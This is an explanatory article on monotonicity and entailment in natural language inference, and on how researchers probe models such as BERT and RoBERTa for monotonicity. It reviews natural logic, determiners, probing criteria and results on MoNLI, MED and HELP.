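# Probing language models for monotonicity and entailment

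## What is monotonicity, and how does it decide what a sentence entails?

Monotonicity is a property of a word's position in a sentence. It determines whether replacing the word with a more general or more specific one is guaranteed to keep a true sentence true. "I ate raspberries for breakfast" entails "I ate fruit for breakfast", so "raspberries" can be replaced with the more general "fruit". Negation reverses the direction, so "I did not eat fruit" entails "I did not eat raspberries", but "I did not eat raspberries" does not entail "I did not eat fruit", because the speaker may have eaten a banana.

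Researchers study monotonicity in language models because the pattern is strict, appears in all kinds of sentences, and depends on small words such as "not", "every" and "without", which a model could ignore and still do well on much ordinary text. They look for it in a model's answers and, using small classifiers called probes, in the vectors the model computes while producing them.

### Entailment and the NLI task

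One sentence entails another when the second must be true if the first is. In an example from *Quantum NLP models on Natural Language Inference* (2025), "Mary ate an apple" entails "Mary ate some fruit". Semanticists test for entailment by joining the first sentence to the denial of the second and checking whether the result is a contradiction. "Mary ate an apple but did not eat any fruit" is a contradiction, so the entailment holds.

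Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A system labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. If the premise is "The cat is on the mat", the hypothesis "The cat is sleeping on the mat" is neutral and "There is no cat on the mat" is a contradiction. Some datasets merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment.

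Projects differ in how strictly they interpret the "must". The annotation guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) take it literally and warn that "sounds likely" is not entailment. A prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asks only whether the hypothesis is "most likely true given the premise". The inference from "Freedonia possesses enriched uranium" to "Freedonia is developing nuclear weapons", which Icard and Moss (2014) present as controversial in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, could pass the second standard but fails the first. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, call the logical properties of the task poorly understood and often mischaracterized. Monotonicity concerns entailment in the strict sense. When Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) collected labels for *Can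 neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, they told annotators to choose entailment only if the hypothesis is true "under any situation that the premise describes".

### Contexts as functions

A context is a sentence with a gap, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast". In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) treat a context as a function *f* that turns a term X into a sentence *f*(X). Terms are ordered by inclusion, where X ⊑ Y means that Y applies to everything X applies to (raspberries ⊑ fruit). Sentences are ordered by entailment, where *f*(X) ⇒ *f*(Y) means that the first entails the second. Monotonicity describes whether *f* preserves or reverses the order of the terms.

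- *f* is upward monotone if it preserves order: for all X and Y, X ⊑ Y implies *f*(X) ⇒ *f*(Y).
- *f* is downward monotone if it reverses order: for all X and Y, X ⊑ Y implies *f*(Y) ⇒ *f*(X).
- *f* is non-monotone if it does neither.

The context "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" is downward monotone. For example, raspberries ⊑ fruit, and "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" entails "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast". One pair of words cannot prove monotonicity, since the definition covers all pairs, but the same reasoning applies to every pair. If nothing I ate is in a set, nothing I ate is in any of its subsets. A single failing pair, however, is enough to disprove a claim of monotonicity.

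Functions on numbers behave in the same way. Icard and Moss point out that 2x and 7 + x preserve the order of their inputs, −x reverses it, and the absolute value |x| does neither. They call order-preserving functions "monotonic" and order-reversing functions "antitonic". Many linguists prefer the terms "upward entailing" and "downward entailing" for the same two properties.

The definitions separate the lexical relation between two words from the monotonicity of the sentence around them. The lexical relation is whether "raspberries", for example, is more general than "fruit", more specific, or neither, regardless of the sentence. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) stresses that monotonicity does not depend on which word fills the gap. The filler can also be a phrase. "Dogs with hats" is more specific than "dogs",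 and "lasts more than six hours" is more specific than "lasts more than two hours".

### Determiners and their two arguments

Determiners such as "every" and "some" take two arguments, so they need two markings. In "Every person bought a movie ticket", the first argument, A, is "person" and the second, B, is "bought a movie ticket". Van Benthem and Icard (2025) show in *Interleaving Logic and Counting* that, for ordinary quantifying determiners, whether the sentence is true depends only on two numbers: *b*, the number of As that are B, and *a*, the number of As that are not.

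| Determiner | True when | First argument (A) | Second argument (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | *b* > 0 | upward | upward |
| every | *a* = 0 | downward | upward |
| no | *b* = 0 | downward | downward |
| most | *b* > *a* | non-monotone | upward |
| exactly three | *b* = 3 | non-monotone | non-monotone |

The two right-hand columns follow from the second. Widening B, say from "bought a movie ticket" to "bought a ticket", can only move As from the *a* group to the *b* group. If *b* > 0, *a* = 0 or *b* > *a* was true before, it stays true, so "some", "every" and "most" are upward monotone in B. Widening B can make *b* = 0 false, but narrowing it cannot. Either change can make *b* = 3 false.

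In a sentence of the form "Most A are B", widening A adds individuals that may or may not be B, and narrowing A removes some individuals. If the sentence has "some" in place of "most" and is true, it stays true when A is widened. With "every" or "no", it stays true when A is narrowed, because each requires a count of zero, and removing individuals cannot raise that count. With "most", a true sentence can become false either way. Suppose there are five dogs, three of them poodles. If one poodle and both of the other dogs bark, then most dogs bark but most poodles do not, so narrowing makes the sentence false. If two poodles bark and the other three dogs are silent, then most poodles bark but most dogs do not, so widening makes it false.

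An inference can change both arguments at once. In an example from Yanaka and colleagues, "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket", which narrows the first argument and widens the second. Expressions other than determiners can also reverse the direction of entailment. Yanaka and colleagues list negation, verbs such as "deny" and "avoid", nouns such as "lack", adverbs such as "hardly", the preposition "without", and conditionals with "if" or "unless".

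The five determiners in the table are uncontroversial, but some others are disputed. Icard and Moss mark "few" as non-monotone in its first argument, while Yanaka and colleagues mark it as downward. They probably differ because "few" can mean either a small number, which stays small when A shrinks, or a small share, which may not stay small. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, points to similar disputes over "many" and "only". For example, "Only Mary ate vegetables" seems to entail "Only Mary ate kale", but only if one grants that Mary ate kale. Choi sorted 200 sentences by hand and compared the results with those of a rule-based program. They differed on 25 sentences, about 10 of them because of words whose monotonicity semanticists still dispute. Anyone who labels a dataset for monotonicity has to choose one analysis of such words.

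Non-monotone determiners may also be unusual among the world's languages. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) cite Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper's proposal that all determiners are monotone, or at least conjunctions of monotone ones. The proposal allows "exactly three" because it means "at least three and at most three". In Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's own earlier experiments, small neural networks learned all the determiners tested, but learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Later work, *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), measures how monotone a function *f* is by comparing it with *f*↑, the smallest upward monotone function that is nowhere below *f*. The measure, mon(*f*) = I(*f*; *f*↑) / H(*f*), is the share of the uncertainty about *f*'s value that knowing *f*↑'s value removes,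 and it equals 1 exactly when *f* is upward monotone.

### How reversals compose

When operators nest, their effects combine. An upward operator keeps the direction and a downward operator flips it, so two downward operators cancel out. A non-monotone operator anywhere above a word removes the guarantee of entailment in both directions. To mark a word's direction, one starts with "upward" for the whole sentence and applies each operator in turn, moving inwards to the word.

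Take "Every student who did not read a novel failed", on the reading where the student read no novel at all.

| Term | Operators above it | Marking | A safe replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| student | "every", first argument (flips) | downward | law student |
| read | "not" (flips), "every", first argument (flips) | upward | read or skim |
| novel | "a" (keeps), "not" (flips), "every", first argument (flips) | upward | book |
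| failed | "every", second argument (keeps) | upward | failed or withdrew |

The third row is surprising because "novel" sits under a negation, yet it can safely be replaced with a more general word, just as in a plain positive sentence. Suppose there are only three students, and Ann read a novel, Ben read a cookery book and Cara read nothing. Ben and Cara did not read a novel, and only Cara did not read a book. If every student who did not read a novel failed, then Ben and Cara both failed, so "Every student who did not read a book failed" is also true. The reverse does not hold. If Cara failed and Ben passed, the sentence with "book" is true but the sentence with "novel" is false. The inference from "novel" to "book" holds for any group of students, because anyone who read no book read no novel.

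The marking depends on how the sentence is read. "Did not read a novel" can also mean that there is at least one novel the student did not read. On that reading, "a" is outside the negation, so only "every" flips the direction for "novel", and the position is downward monotone. The sentence then entails "Every student who did not read a Russian novel failed", read in the same way. Determining the marking therefore requires working out the sentence's structure, not just counting its negative words.

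In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning start from the word and work outwards, with the same result. In "Nobody can enter without pants", "pants" is more specific than "clothes". "Without" reverses that relation, "can" keeps it, and "nobody" reverses it again, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". Such nesting has no upper limit. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020) emphasises that the number of inference patterns is potentially infinite, which means that no list of memorised patterns could cover them all.

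Many papers use "monotonicity" and "polarity" interchangeably because the two are closely related. Strictly, monotonicity is a property of a function, while polarity is the plus or minus sign on a particular occurrence of a word in a parsed sentence.

### Natural logic

Natural logic uses only lexical relations and monotonicity to derive entailments from word substitutions. It does not require translating the sentences into a formal language. When a premise and hypothesis differ by one substitution, a table can show the whole method.

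| Context | New term is more general | New term is more specific | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| upward monotone | entailment | neutral | no entailment |
| downward monotone | neutral | entailment | no entailment |
| non-monotone | neutral | neutral | no entailment |

A substitution in the wrong direction gives neutral, as *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) illustrates with "dogs" and "animal". It cannot give a contradiction in the first two rows, because the hypothesis entails the premise there, so both are true whenever the hypothesis is true. In the last column the label may be neutral or contradiction. "Felix is a cat" contradicts "Felix is a dog", but if "I ate apples" is true, "I ate pears" may be true or false. The table does not cover synonyms, but swapping "sofa" for "couch" preserves truth in any of these contexts.

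Monotonicity appeals to experimenters because, as the table shows, two hidden features with a handful of values fully determine the right answer. But people's judgments often differ from the rule's labels. Yanaka and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge each of 15,339 pairs labelled by the rule, and all three agreed with the rule on only 3,354 of them, about 22%. Workers could reject clumsy sentences as unnatural, which explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

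MacCartney and Manning trace the idea to Aristotle's syllogisms and take the name "natural logic" from the linguist George Lakoff, who used it in 1970. Johan van Benthem proposed the marking procedure in 1986, and Víctor Sánchez Valencia developed it into a "monotonicity calculus" in 1991. *Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) brought the approach to NLI. Monotonicity completely settles a well-defined class of inferences, but it cannot settle many others, such as the inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", which requires relations of exclusion that the monotonicity calculus lacks. MacCartney and Manning's later model adds these relations. A program based on that model reached 70% accuracy on the single-premise problems of FraCaS, a test suite designed by semanticists, and got all but one of the quantifier problems right. On longer and more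 natural texts, where paraphrase and background knowledge matter more, its accuracy was 59% when choosing between two labels.

"Non-monotonic reasoning" is a standard term in logic and AI for reasoning in which a new premise can force one to withdraw a conclusion, which is a different sense of monotonicity from the one in this section. For example, someone who has concluded that Tweety flies would withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

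### Negative polarity items

Monotonicity also affects where some words can appear. A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word or phrase such as "any", "ever", "yet" or "at all" that is mostly acceptable only in downward monotone contexts. "No one found any evidence" is acceptable, but "Everyone found any evidence" is not. "Every" is downward monotone in its first argument but not its second, so "Every student who has ever failed complained" is acceptable and "Every student has ever failed" is not. The match is imperfect, since questions such as "Do you have any evidence?" admit NPIs without being downward monotone in any straightforward sense. Icard and Moss also cite preliminary experiments in which speakers' own impressions of monotonicity seemed to predict their judgements of NPIs better than the logical facts did. Still, they describe an algorithm that found new downward monotone operators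 with 80% precision by searching a text collection for expressions that occur near NPIs more often than expected by chance. A language model might therefore, in principle, learn about monotonicity from where NPIs occur in ordinary text.

### Encoders, decoders and hidden states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector and mixes in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. When the vector for "novel" enters the first layer, it contains no information about "every" or "not". If a later hidden state for "novel" reflects the monotonicity of its position, the layers must have added that information from the other words.

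An encoder is a network that turns a text into vectors, usually one per token. The best-known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In BERT, each token's vector can depend on the tokens before and after it. In decoder-only models, the type behind nearly all current large language models, it can depend only on the token itself and earlier ones. The hidden state for "novel" in such a model can reflect the earlier words "every" and "not" but not the later word "failed". When the premise comes first, its hidden states cannot depend on the hypothesis.

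Both types get most of their training from unlabelled text, in a phase called pretraining. BERT learns to fill in masked words, and decoder-only models learn to predict the next token. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. To turn BERT into an NLI system, researchers join the premise and hypothesis into one input and put a special token called CLS, for "classification", in front. That token's final hidden state, the CLS vector, feeds a small classifier with one output per label. Training on labelled pairs adjusts both the classifier and BERT. Rozanova and colleagues study models of this kind, fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, two large collections of labelled sentence pairs.

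The label thus comes from the CLS vector alone, while information about a single word may be in that word's hidden state several layers earlier. Decoder-only models usually have no CLS token and can output the label as text. Their nearest equivalent to the CLS vector is the hidden state of the last input token, because only that token can attend to the whole input.

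## What would it mean for a language model to represent monotonicity?

The claim that a language model "represents monotonicity" may be about its answers, the information in its hidden states, or how it uses that information to produce the answers. The table separates five versions of the claim. Researchers test them with different methods, and a model can satisfy one version without satisfying the next.

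| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: the model labels monotonicity inferences correctly | Correct labels for new words and new contexts, with substitutions in both directions | Errors that cluster in downward monotone contexts |
| Decodability: a simple probe can read the marking from hidden states | High accuracy on contexts absent from the probe's training data | Failure of many different probes |
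| Shared code: "not", "no", "rarely" and the first argument of "every" all leave the same kind of trace in the vectors | A probe trained on some operators works on an operator it has never met | Each operator needs its own probe |
| Use: the model's answers depend on that code | Erasing or altering the code changes the answers | The answers stay the same without the code |
| Rule-like use: the answers depend on the code as natural logic requires | Reversing the code swaps entailment and neutral, for substitutions in both directions | The code pushes the answer towards one label only |

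Correct answers are weak evidence about what happens inside a model. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, point out that a model could pass an ordinary test by memorising a label for each pair of words, with and without negation. They therefore tested their models on words that had not appeared under negation in training. They considered even success on that test weak evidence, because a model that generalises need not have any particular internal structure.

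Decodability has the opposite weakness, since a property can be present in a model's vectors without affecting its answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property from trained models' vectors even when the property made no difference to the right answers in the training data. One reason, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a vector may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

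The probe also has to be simple. A sentence's text, on a given reading, determines all its markings, so vectors that preserve the text contain the markings in some form, and a powerful probe could work them out itself. Researchers therefore favour linear probes, which only take weighted sums of a vector's entries, and many also report selectivity, a check on memorisation. A failed probe proves less than a successful one because, as Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*, the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot read.

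A probe can also succeed on many operators without a shared code, by relying on one part of the vector for "not" and another for "every". To test for this, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, sorted sentences into nine classes by type of expression, such as adverbs, conditionals and "only", then trained a probe on eight classes and tested it on the ninth. A model could still represent monotonicity even if the probe failed this test. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may hold its representations in several places and formats, and a model could represent monotonicity this way, separately for "not" and "every".

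The difference between use and rule-like use is easiest to see in symbols. Let *m* be +1 for an upward monotone context and −1 for a downward one. Let *r* be +1 if the new term is more general and −1 if it is more specific. Natural logic then gives entailment when *m* × *r* = +1 and neutral when it is −1. A model that follows the rule must change its label when exactly one of *m* and *r* changes, and keep it when both change. A model that answers "neutral" whenever its code indicates a downward context also uses the code, but its answers in downward contexts are right only when the new term is more general, which is half the time in a balanced test.

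### Where in the model to look

Monotonicity is a property of positions in a sentence, not of the sentence as a whole. In "Every student who did not read a novel failed", the position of "student" is downward monotone and the position of "novel" is upward monotone. A single vector for the sentence could therefore contain a list of markings for different positions, or the marking for one given position, but not a marking for the whole sentence.

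When the premise and hypothesis of an NLI pair differ at only one position, the CLS vector for the pair could represent whether that position is upward or downward monotone. A single marking is not enough when the hypothesis changes two positions that need opposite markings. For example, in the step from "Every person bought a movie ticket" to "Every young person bought a ticket", "person" is in a downward monotone position and "movie ticket" is in an upward monotone one.

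Rozanova and colleagues take the final-layer vectors of the two substituted words, average over tokens when a term has several, and concatenate the results. In a BERT-type encoder, these vectors can reflect the whole context, including the marking. They can also probe the same concatenated vector for the lexical relation and compare that score with the one for monotonicity.

Geiger and colleagues examine the two substituted words and the CLS token at all 12 layers of BERT, which makes 36 locations. Their probes predict the lexical relation *r* and the final label, not the marking *m*. With only two labels, *r* and the label together determine *m*, since *m* is +1 exactly when substituting the more general term yields entailment. But even if linear probes can recover *r* and the label separately, a linear probe may be unable to recover *m*, because a product of two signs is not a weighted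 sum of them. The CLS vector may also have lost a marking that the model used earlier, because by the last layer the classifier needs only the label.

In *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), the probe has to predict the monotonicity marking of every token. This is the most demanding choice because one sentence often contains both markings, so a probe cannot do well by classifying the sentence as a whole. However, the target labels come from an automatic annotation tool, so the probe also has to learn any mistakes the tool makes.

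Jumelet and colleagues probe the hidden state at the token just before an NPI, such as "not" in "Mary did not ever complain". They study recurrent language models, which read from left to right and predict the next word by a linear operation on the current hidden state. They argue that if the probability of "ever" depends on monotonicity, then monotonicity must be linearly readable from that hidden state. The NPI also cannot influence the hidden state, because the model has not read it yet. However, the hidden state might encode only that an NPI can come next, not which inferences are valid.

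In decoder-only models, word order limits the choice further. In "That Ann bought novels is not true", the position of "novels" is downward monotone because of "not", which comes later, so the hidden state for "novels" cannot reflect its monotonicity. If the sentence is the premise of an NLI pair, the hidden state for the substituted word in the hypothesis can reflect it, because the model has already processed the whole premise.

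### A probe for monotonicity or for the word "not"?

In ordinary text, a negative word nearby is a good clue that a position is downward monotone. A probe may therefore score well by detecting the word "not" rather than its logical effect. The two can't be told apart on some datasets, such as MoNLI, a set of 2,678 NLI pairs built by Geiger and colleagues. In 1,202 of the pairs, the substitution falls within the scope of "not" (the part of the sentence it applies to), and in the other 1,476 no downward operator affects it. The algorithm they look for inside BERT checks only whether the example contains "not", which is enough to label every pair correctly.

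Separating the two explanations takes contexts in which they disagree. In the eight below, the gap takes a plural noun such as "novels" or "books". Half are upward monotone and half downward, and within each half, two contain a negative word and two do not. The last three columns show how three crude rules perform:

- The detector outputs "downward" if the context contains any negative word.
- The counter outputs "downward" if the context contains exactly one negative word.
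- The scope rule outputs "downward" if the gap is in the scope of at least one negative word.

| Context | Marking | Detector | Counter | Scope rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bought ___. | upward | right | right | right |
| Every child bought ___. | upward | right | right | right |
| Every child who bought ___ smiled. | downward | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| At most two children bought ___. | downward | wrong | wrong | wrong |
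| Ann did not buy ___. | downward | right | right | right |
| No child bought ___. | downward | right | right | right |
| It is not true that Ann did not buy ___. | upward | wrong | right | wrong |
| Ann, who was not in a hurry, bought ___. | upward | wrong | wrong | right |
| Score | | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The detector gets 4 of 8 right, which is chance. Adding "every" and "at most" to its list of words raises the score only to 5 of 8, because it then gets "Every child bought ___" wrong. A rule that combines counting with scope, but covers only negative words, gets 6 of 8. To get all eight right, a rule has to specify which operators reverse direction, which of their arguments they affect, and that two reversals cancel.

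On any other test set, the detector's accuracy is the share of contexts that are either downward with a negative word or upward without one. If 90 of 100 test contexts fit that pattern, a probe that scores 90% may be detecting only negative words. Reporting the other ten separately helps, because the detector gets all of them wrong, while a probe that detects monotonicity should do about as well on them as on the rest. Total scores can also hide the kind of error. A rule that always outputs "upward" gets 4 of 8 in the table, just like the detector, but it fails on the four downward contexts. Rozanova and colleagues describe NLI models that tend to behave this way.

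A similar problem arises with a model's answers. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) expanded each negated MoNLI example into a set of six, with up to two negations inside or outside the relevant scope. It tested DeBERTa, a later BERT-type encoder, after fine-tuning on general NLI data and MoNLI. The model labelled 100% of the examples correctly when the only negation had scope over the substitution, 87.5% when it did not, and 8.9% when there were two negations and both had scope. A plain detector of "not" would also have failed on the out-of-scope examples, so the model's behaviour looks more like the scope rule, which accounts for scope but does not let two negations cancel. After training on *ScoNe*'s examples as well, the model scored 100% in all six conditions.

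Yetman discusses a parallel case involving truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of LLaMA, a large language model. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Yetman replies that such a probe still reveals information about truth, though indirectly, and that not every correlation is spurious. Likewise, the presence of "not" is informative about monotonicity in most text, and a model might make good use of it. But a model that relied on it would fail wherever natural logic and word-spotting disagree.

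### Information, use and the possibility of error

Philosophers of cognitive science usually hold that correlation with a property is not enough for representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

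For the information criterion, Harding requires a probe that succeeds on inputs outside its training data. The underlying measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. It depends heavily on the choice of sentences. In MoNLI, knowing whether a sentence contains "not" removes all of the roughly 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the marking. In the eight contexts above, the marking is uncertain by exactly 1 bit, and knowing whether a context contains a negative word removes none of it. A vector that records only the presence of "not" would therefore meet the criterion on MoNLI and fail it on the eight contexts.

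To test whether a model uses a property, Harding proposes editing the vector so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same output as before. Performance should then get worse in a way that makes sense for that property. For monotonicity, the edit should erase the marking and leave the lexical relation alone. A model that used the marking should then make more errors choosing between entailment and neutral when "fruit" becomes "raspberries", but not when "sofa" becomes "couch", since the marking makes no difference there. If its answers for synonyms get worse too, the edit has probably damaged something else.

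The possibility of error matters because correlation alone does not allow for it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Use and usability* with people who see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and outlets. If representing something just means carrying information about it, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". The response counts as an error only if we assume that the area's job is to find faces.

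"Ann, who was not in a hurry, bought novels" raises the same difficulty. Suppose the hidden state for "novels" looks as it usually does in downward monotone contexts. The state could be incorrectly marking the position as downward monotone, or correctly recording that the sentence contains a negative word. How the later layers use the state can help to decide between these. If they treat the position as downward monotone, and the model therefore rejects the inference from "novels" to "books", the state has worked as an incorrect marking of monotonicity.

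A model that treats downward monotone contexts as upward may not encode monotonicity at all, or it may encode the wrong value. Harding's test is to push the vector towards the correct value and see whether the answer improves. If it does, the later layers can use the encoded value, and the earlier layers supplied the wrong one. A common shortcut, called an interchange intervention, is to insert a vector from another sentence, but Harding warns that this assumes the other sentence's vector encodes the right value.

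Yetman accepts criteria close to Harding's for information and use but drops the one about error, because failure need not come from a faulty representation. A driver with a perfect map will reliably get lost if they read it upside down, and a model could have every monotonicity marking right but apply the rule backwards. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city, and a representation of monotonicity should help to explain behaviour wherever monotonicity matters. That includes at least judging inferences and placing words such as "any". A code that affected only the placement of "any" could satisfy Harding's criteria for that task but would be a poor candidate for a general representation of monotonicity.

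A model's apparent code for monotonicity might not represent monotonicity. Harding allows that when two properties are so closely correlated that one can't be changed without the other, there may be no fact about which of them a model represents. Being downward monotone and allowing a negative polarity item (NPI) are correlated in this way. Questions could help to separate them, because they allow NPIs but are not clearly downward monotone. However, Jumelet and colleagues classify questions as downward monotone in their test sentences. They leave open whether their models learned which inferences are valid or some other property that these contexts share.

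## Do models draw the right inferences in downward monotone contexts?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested models trained on the standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Most did much better in upward monotone contexts than in downward ones, where the best-known models scored below chance. Extra training on downward examples fixed most of the errors on simple sentences but not on more complex ones. Some large language models from 2025 and 2026 do well on related tasks, but there appears to be no published test of the strongest ones on the monotonicity datasets described below.

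### Wrong answers under "not"

The starkest result comes from MoNLI, a dataset that Geiger and colleagues published in 2020. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Every new noun also occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words cannot explain a failure. The original and edited sentences form two pairs, one in each direction, and only one pair is an entailment. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the other way round.

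The table shows the percentage accuracy of four models trained on SNLI. The last two columns give their accuracy after fine-tuning on some of the negated pairs. CBOW is a simple model that ignores word order, while BiLSTM and ESIM are recurrent networks.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI, after fine-tuning | MoNLI with "not", after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
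| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT labeled only about 26 of the 1,202 negated pairs correctly. Guessing at random or always giving the same label would have got about 600 right. To be wrong so consistently, a model has to distinguish the two kinds of pair and swap their labels. BERT's labels evidently reflected the fact that flowers are plants, but they were the labels that would be correct if "not" were absent. In the notation of the previous section, they followed the lexical relation *r* alone, when they should have followed *m* × *r*.

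A larger encoder had the same problem. Rozanova and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained on more text, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. The model scored 95.2% on MoNLI's upward monotone contexts and 5.3% on its downward monotone ones.

### A wider range of operators

MoNLI's only downward operator is "not". The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka and colleagues published in 2019, also covers determiners, conditionals and other operators. It has 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone pairs. For most pairs, a program marked the monotonicity of phrases in existing sentences, and crowd workers rewrote the marked phrases to be more specific. Yanaka and colleagues kept the pairs on which all three judges agreed with the label predicted by monotonicity, and added more by swapping premise and hypothesis where possible. The other 1,314 pairs came from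 linguistics papers and older test suites.

BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 82.7% on the upward pairs and 22.8% on the downward ones. Since 63% of the downward pairs are entailments, always answering "entailment" would have scored 63%, and never answering it would have scored 37%. BERT scored below both, so a preference for one label cannot explain its result. But BiMPM, an older network trained on SNLI, did slightly better on downward pairs (57.6%) than on upward ones (53.5%).

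BERT also seemed not to distinguish "few", which is downward monotone in its second argument, from "a few", which is upward monotone. Of the 394 problems that every model got wrong, 148 contained "few". When Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few" in these problems, or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers, although the correct answers had changed.

The MoNLI results fit the common summary that the models treat every context as upward monotone, but BERT's accuracy on MED's pairs with "and" and "or", shown below, does not.

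| Change between premise and hypothesis | Upward monotone | Downward monotone |
|---|---|---|
| adding or dropping a phrase with "and" | 94.3% | 24.5% |
| adding or dropping a phrase with "or" | 4.2% | 80.4% |

"Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced". A model that treated every context as upward monotone would get such pairs right, but BERT got nearly all of them wrong. Its scores better fit a cruder rule, in which removing words gives an entailment and adding words does not. That rule happens to be right for "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold", which entails "Not many campers have caught a cold". It cannot explain the MoNLI results, because those pairs replace one noun with another and keep the sentence the same length. BERT probably relied on several shortcuts, none of which required working out the monotonicity of the context.

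### Was the training data to blame?

Geiger and colleagues traced the failure to gaps in the training data. Only 38 examples in SNLI have negation in both the premise and the hypothesis, so a model can do well on SNLI without learning how "not" affects word substitutions.

Adding MultiNLI to the training data hardly changed the scores, but this is a weak test of this explanation because MultiNLI contains few downward inferences. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 in its training set. About 18,000 of its examples have negation in both sentences, but such a pair is a downward inference only if a term under the negation becomes more specific.

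A more direct test was to fine-tune the models on some of the negated MoNLI pairs and test them on others whose substituted words did not appear in the fine-tuning pairs. BERT's accuracy rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, and its SNLI score barely changed. A version of BERT fine-tuned only on the negated pairs, without SNLI, reached 96.7%, but one with no pretraining reached only 62.3%. BERT had apparently learned how the words were related during pretraining, and needed only a modest number of examples to learn to reverse that relation.

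The models may still have learned something simple. CBOW reached 95.5% even though it ignores word order and so cannot work out which words "not" applies to. Every fine-tuning example also contained "not", so a model could have passed by learning to reverse the lexical relation in all sentences, with or without negation. BERT's steady SNLI score suggests that it did not do this. ESIM may have partly done so, since its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

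### Training on many downward operators

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) tried a broader remedy with *HELP*, a set of about 36,000 training pairs, of which 21,192 are downward and 7,784 upward. A program generated the pairs by finding operators in parsed sentences, working out the monotonicity of their arguments, and replacing words or dropping phrases. The researchers checked 500 pairs and judged 146 of them unnatural, including one with the premise "You have no driving happening".

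Training BERT on both MultiNLI and HELP raised its accuracy on MED's downward pairs from 22.8% to 70.3%, but lowered its accuracy on upward pairs from 82.7% to 76.0%. The kind of training example seems to matter more than the number. On a separate set of 30 downward problems, BERT's answers had a correlation of −0.675 with the correct ones before the extra training. Adding HELP raised the correlation to 0.298, while adding 500,000 artificial pairs with several quantifiers but no word replacements raised it only to −0.493.

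However, BERT did not learn how reversals combine. MED has 240 upward pairs in which the changed phrase is inside two downward operators, which cancel out. BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7% after training with HELP. Before training, it ignored both reversals and was often right by accident, and afterwards it seems to have applied only one. The DeBERTa model described in the previous section made the same mistake after training on MoNLI.

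Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 HELP examples, varying the shares of upward and downward pairs. Once more than half were downward, BERT did better on downward inferences than on upward ones. They concluded that accuracy depended on which direction was more common in the training set, and that the models might not be capturing how operators relate to their arguments.

RoBERTa did better on simple sentences. After Rozanova and colleagues fine-tuned it on HELP, it scored 98.7% on MoNLI's downward monotone contexts and still scored 94.7% on the upward monotone ones, so it had not simply learned to reverse all its answers. But its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.5% on MED's upward pairs and from 94.1% to 82.7% on MultiNLI. BERT lost only 0.2 points on MultiNLI, probably because it trained on MultiNLI and HELP together, whereas RoBERTa trained on HELP afterwards.

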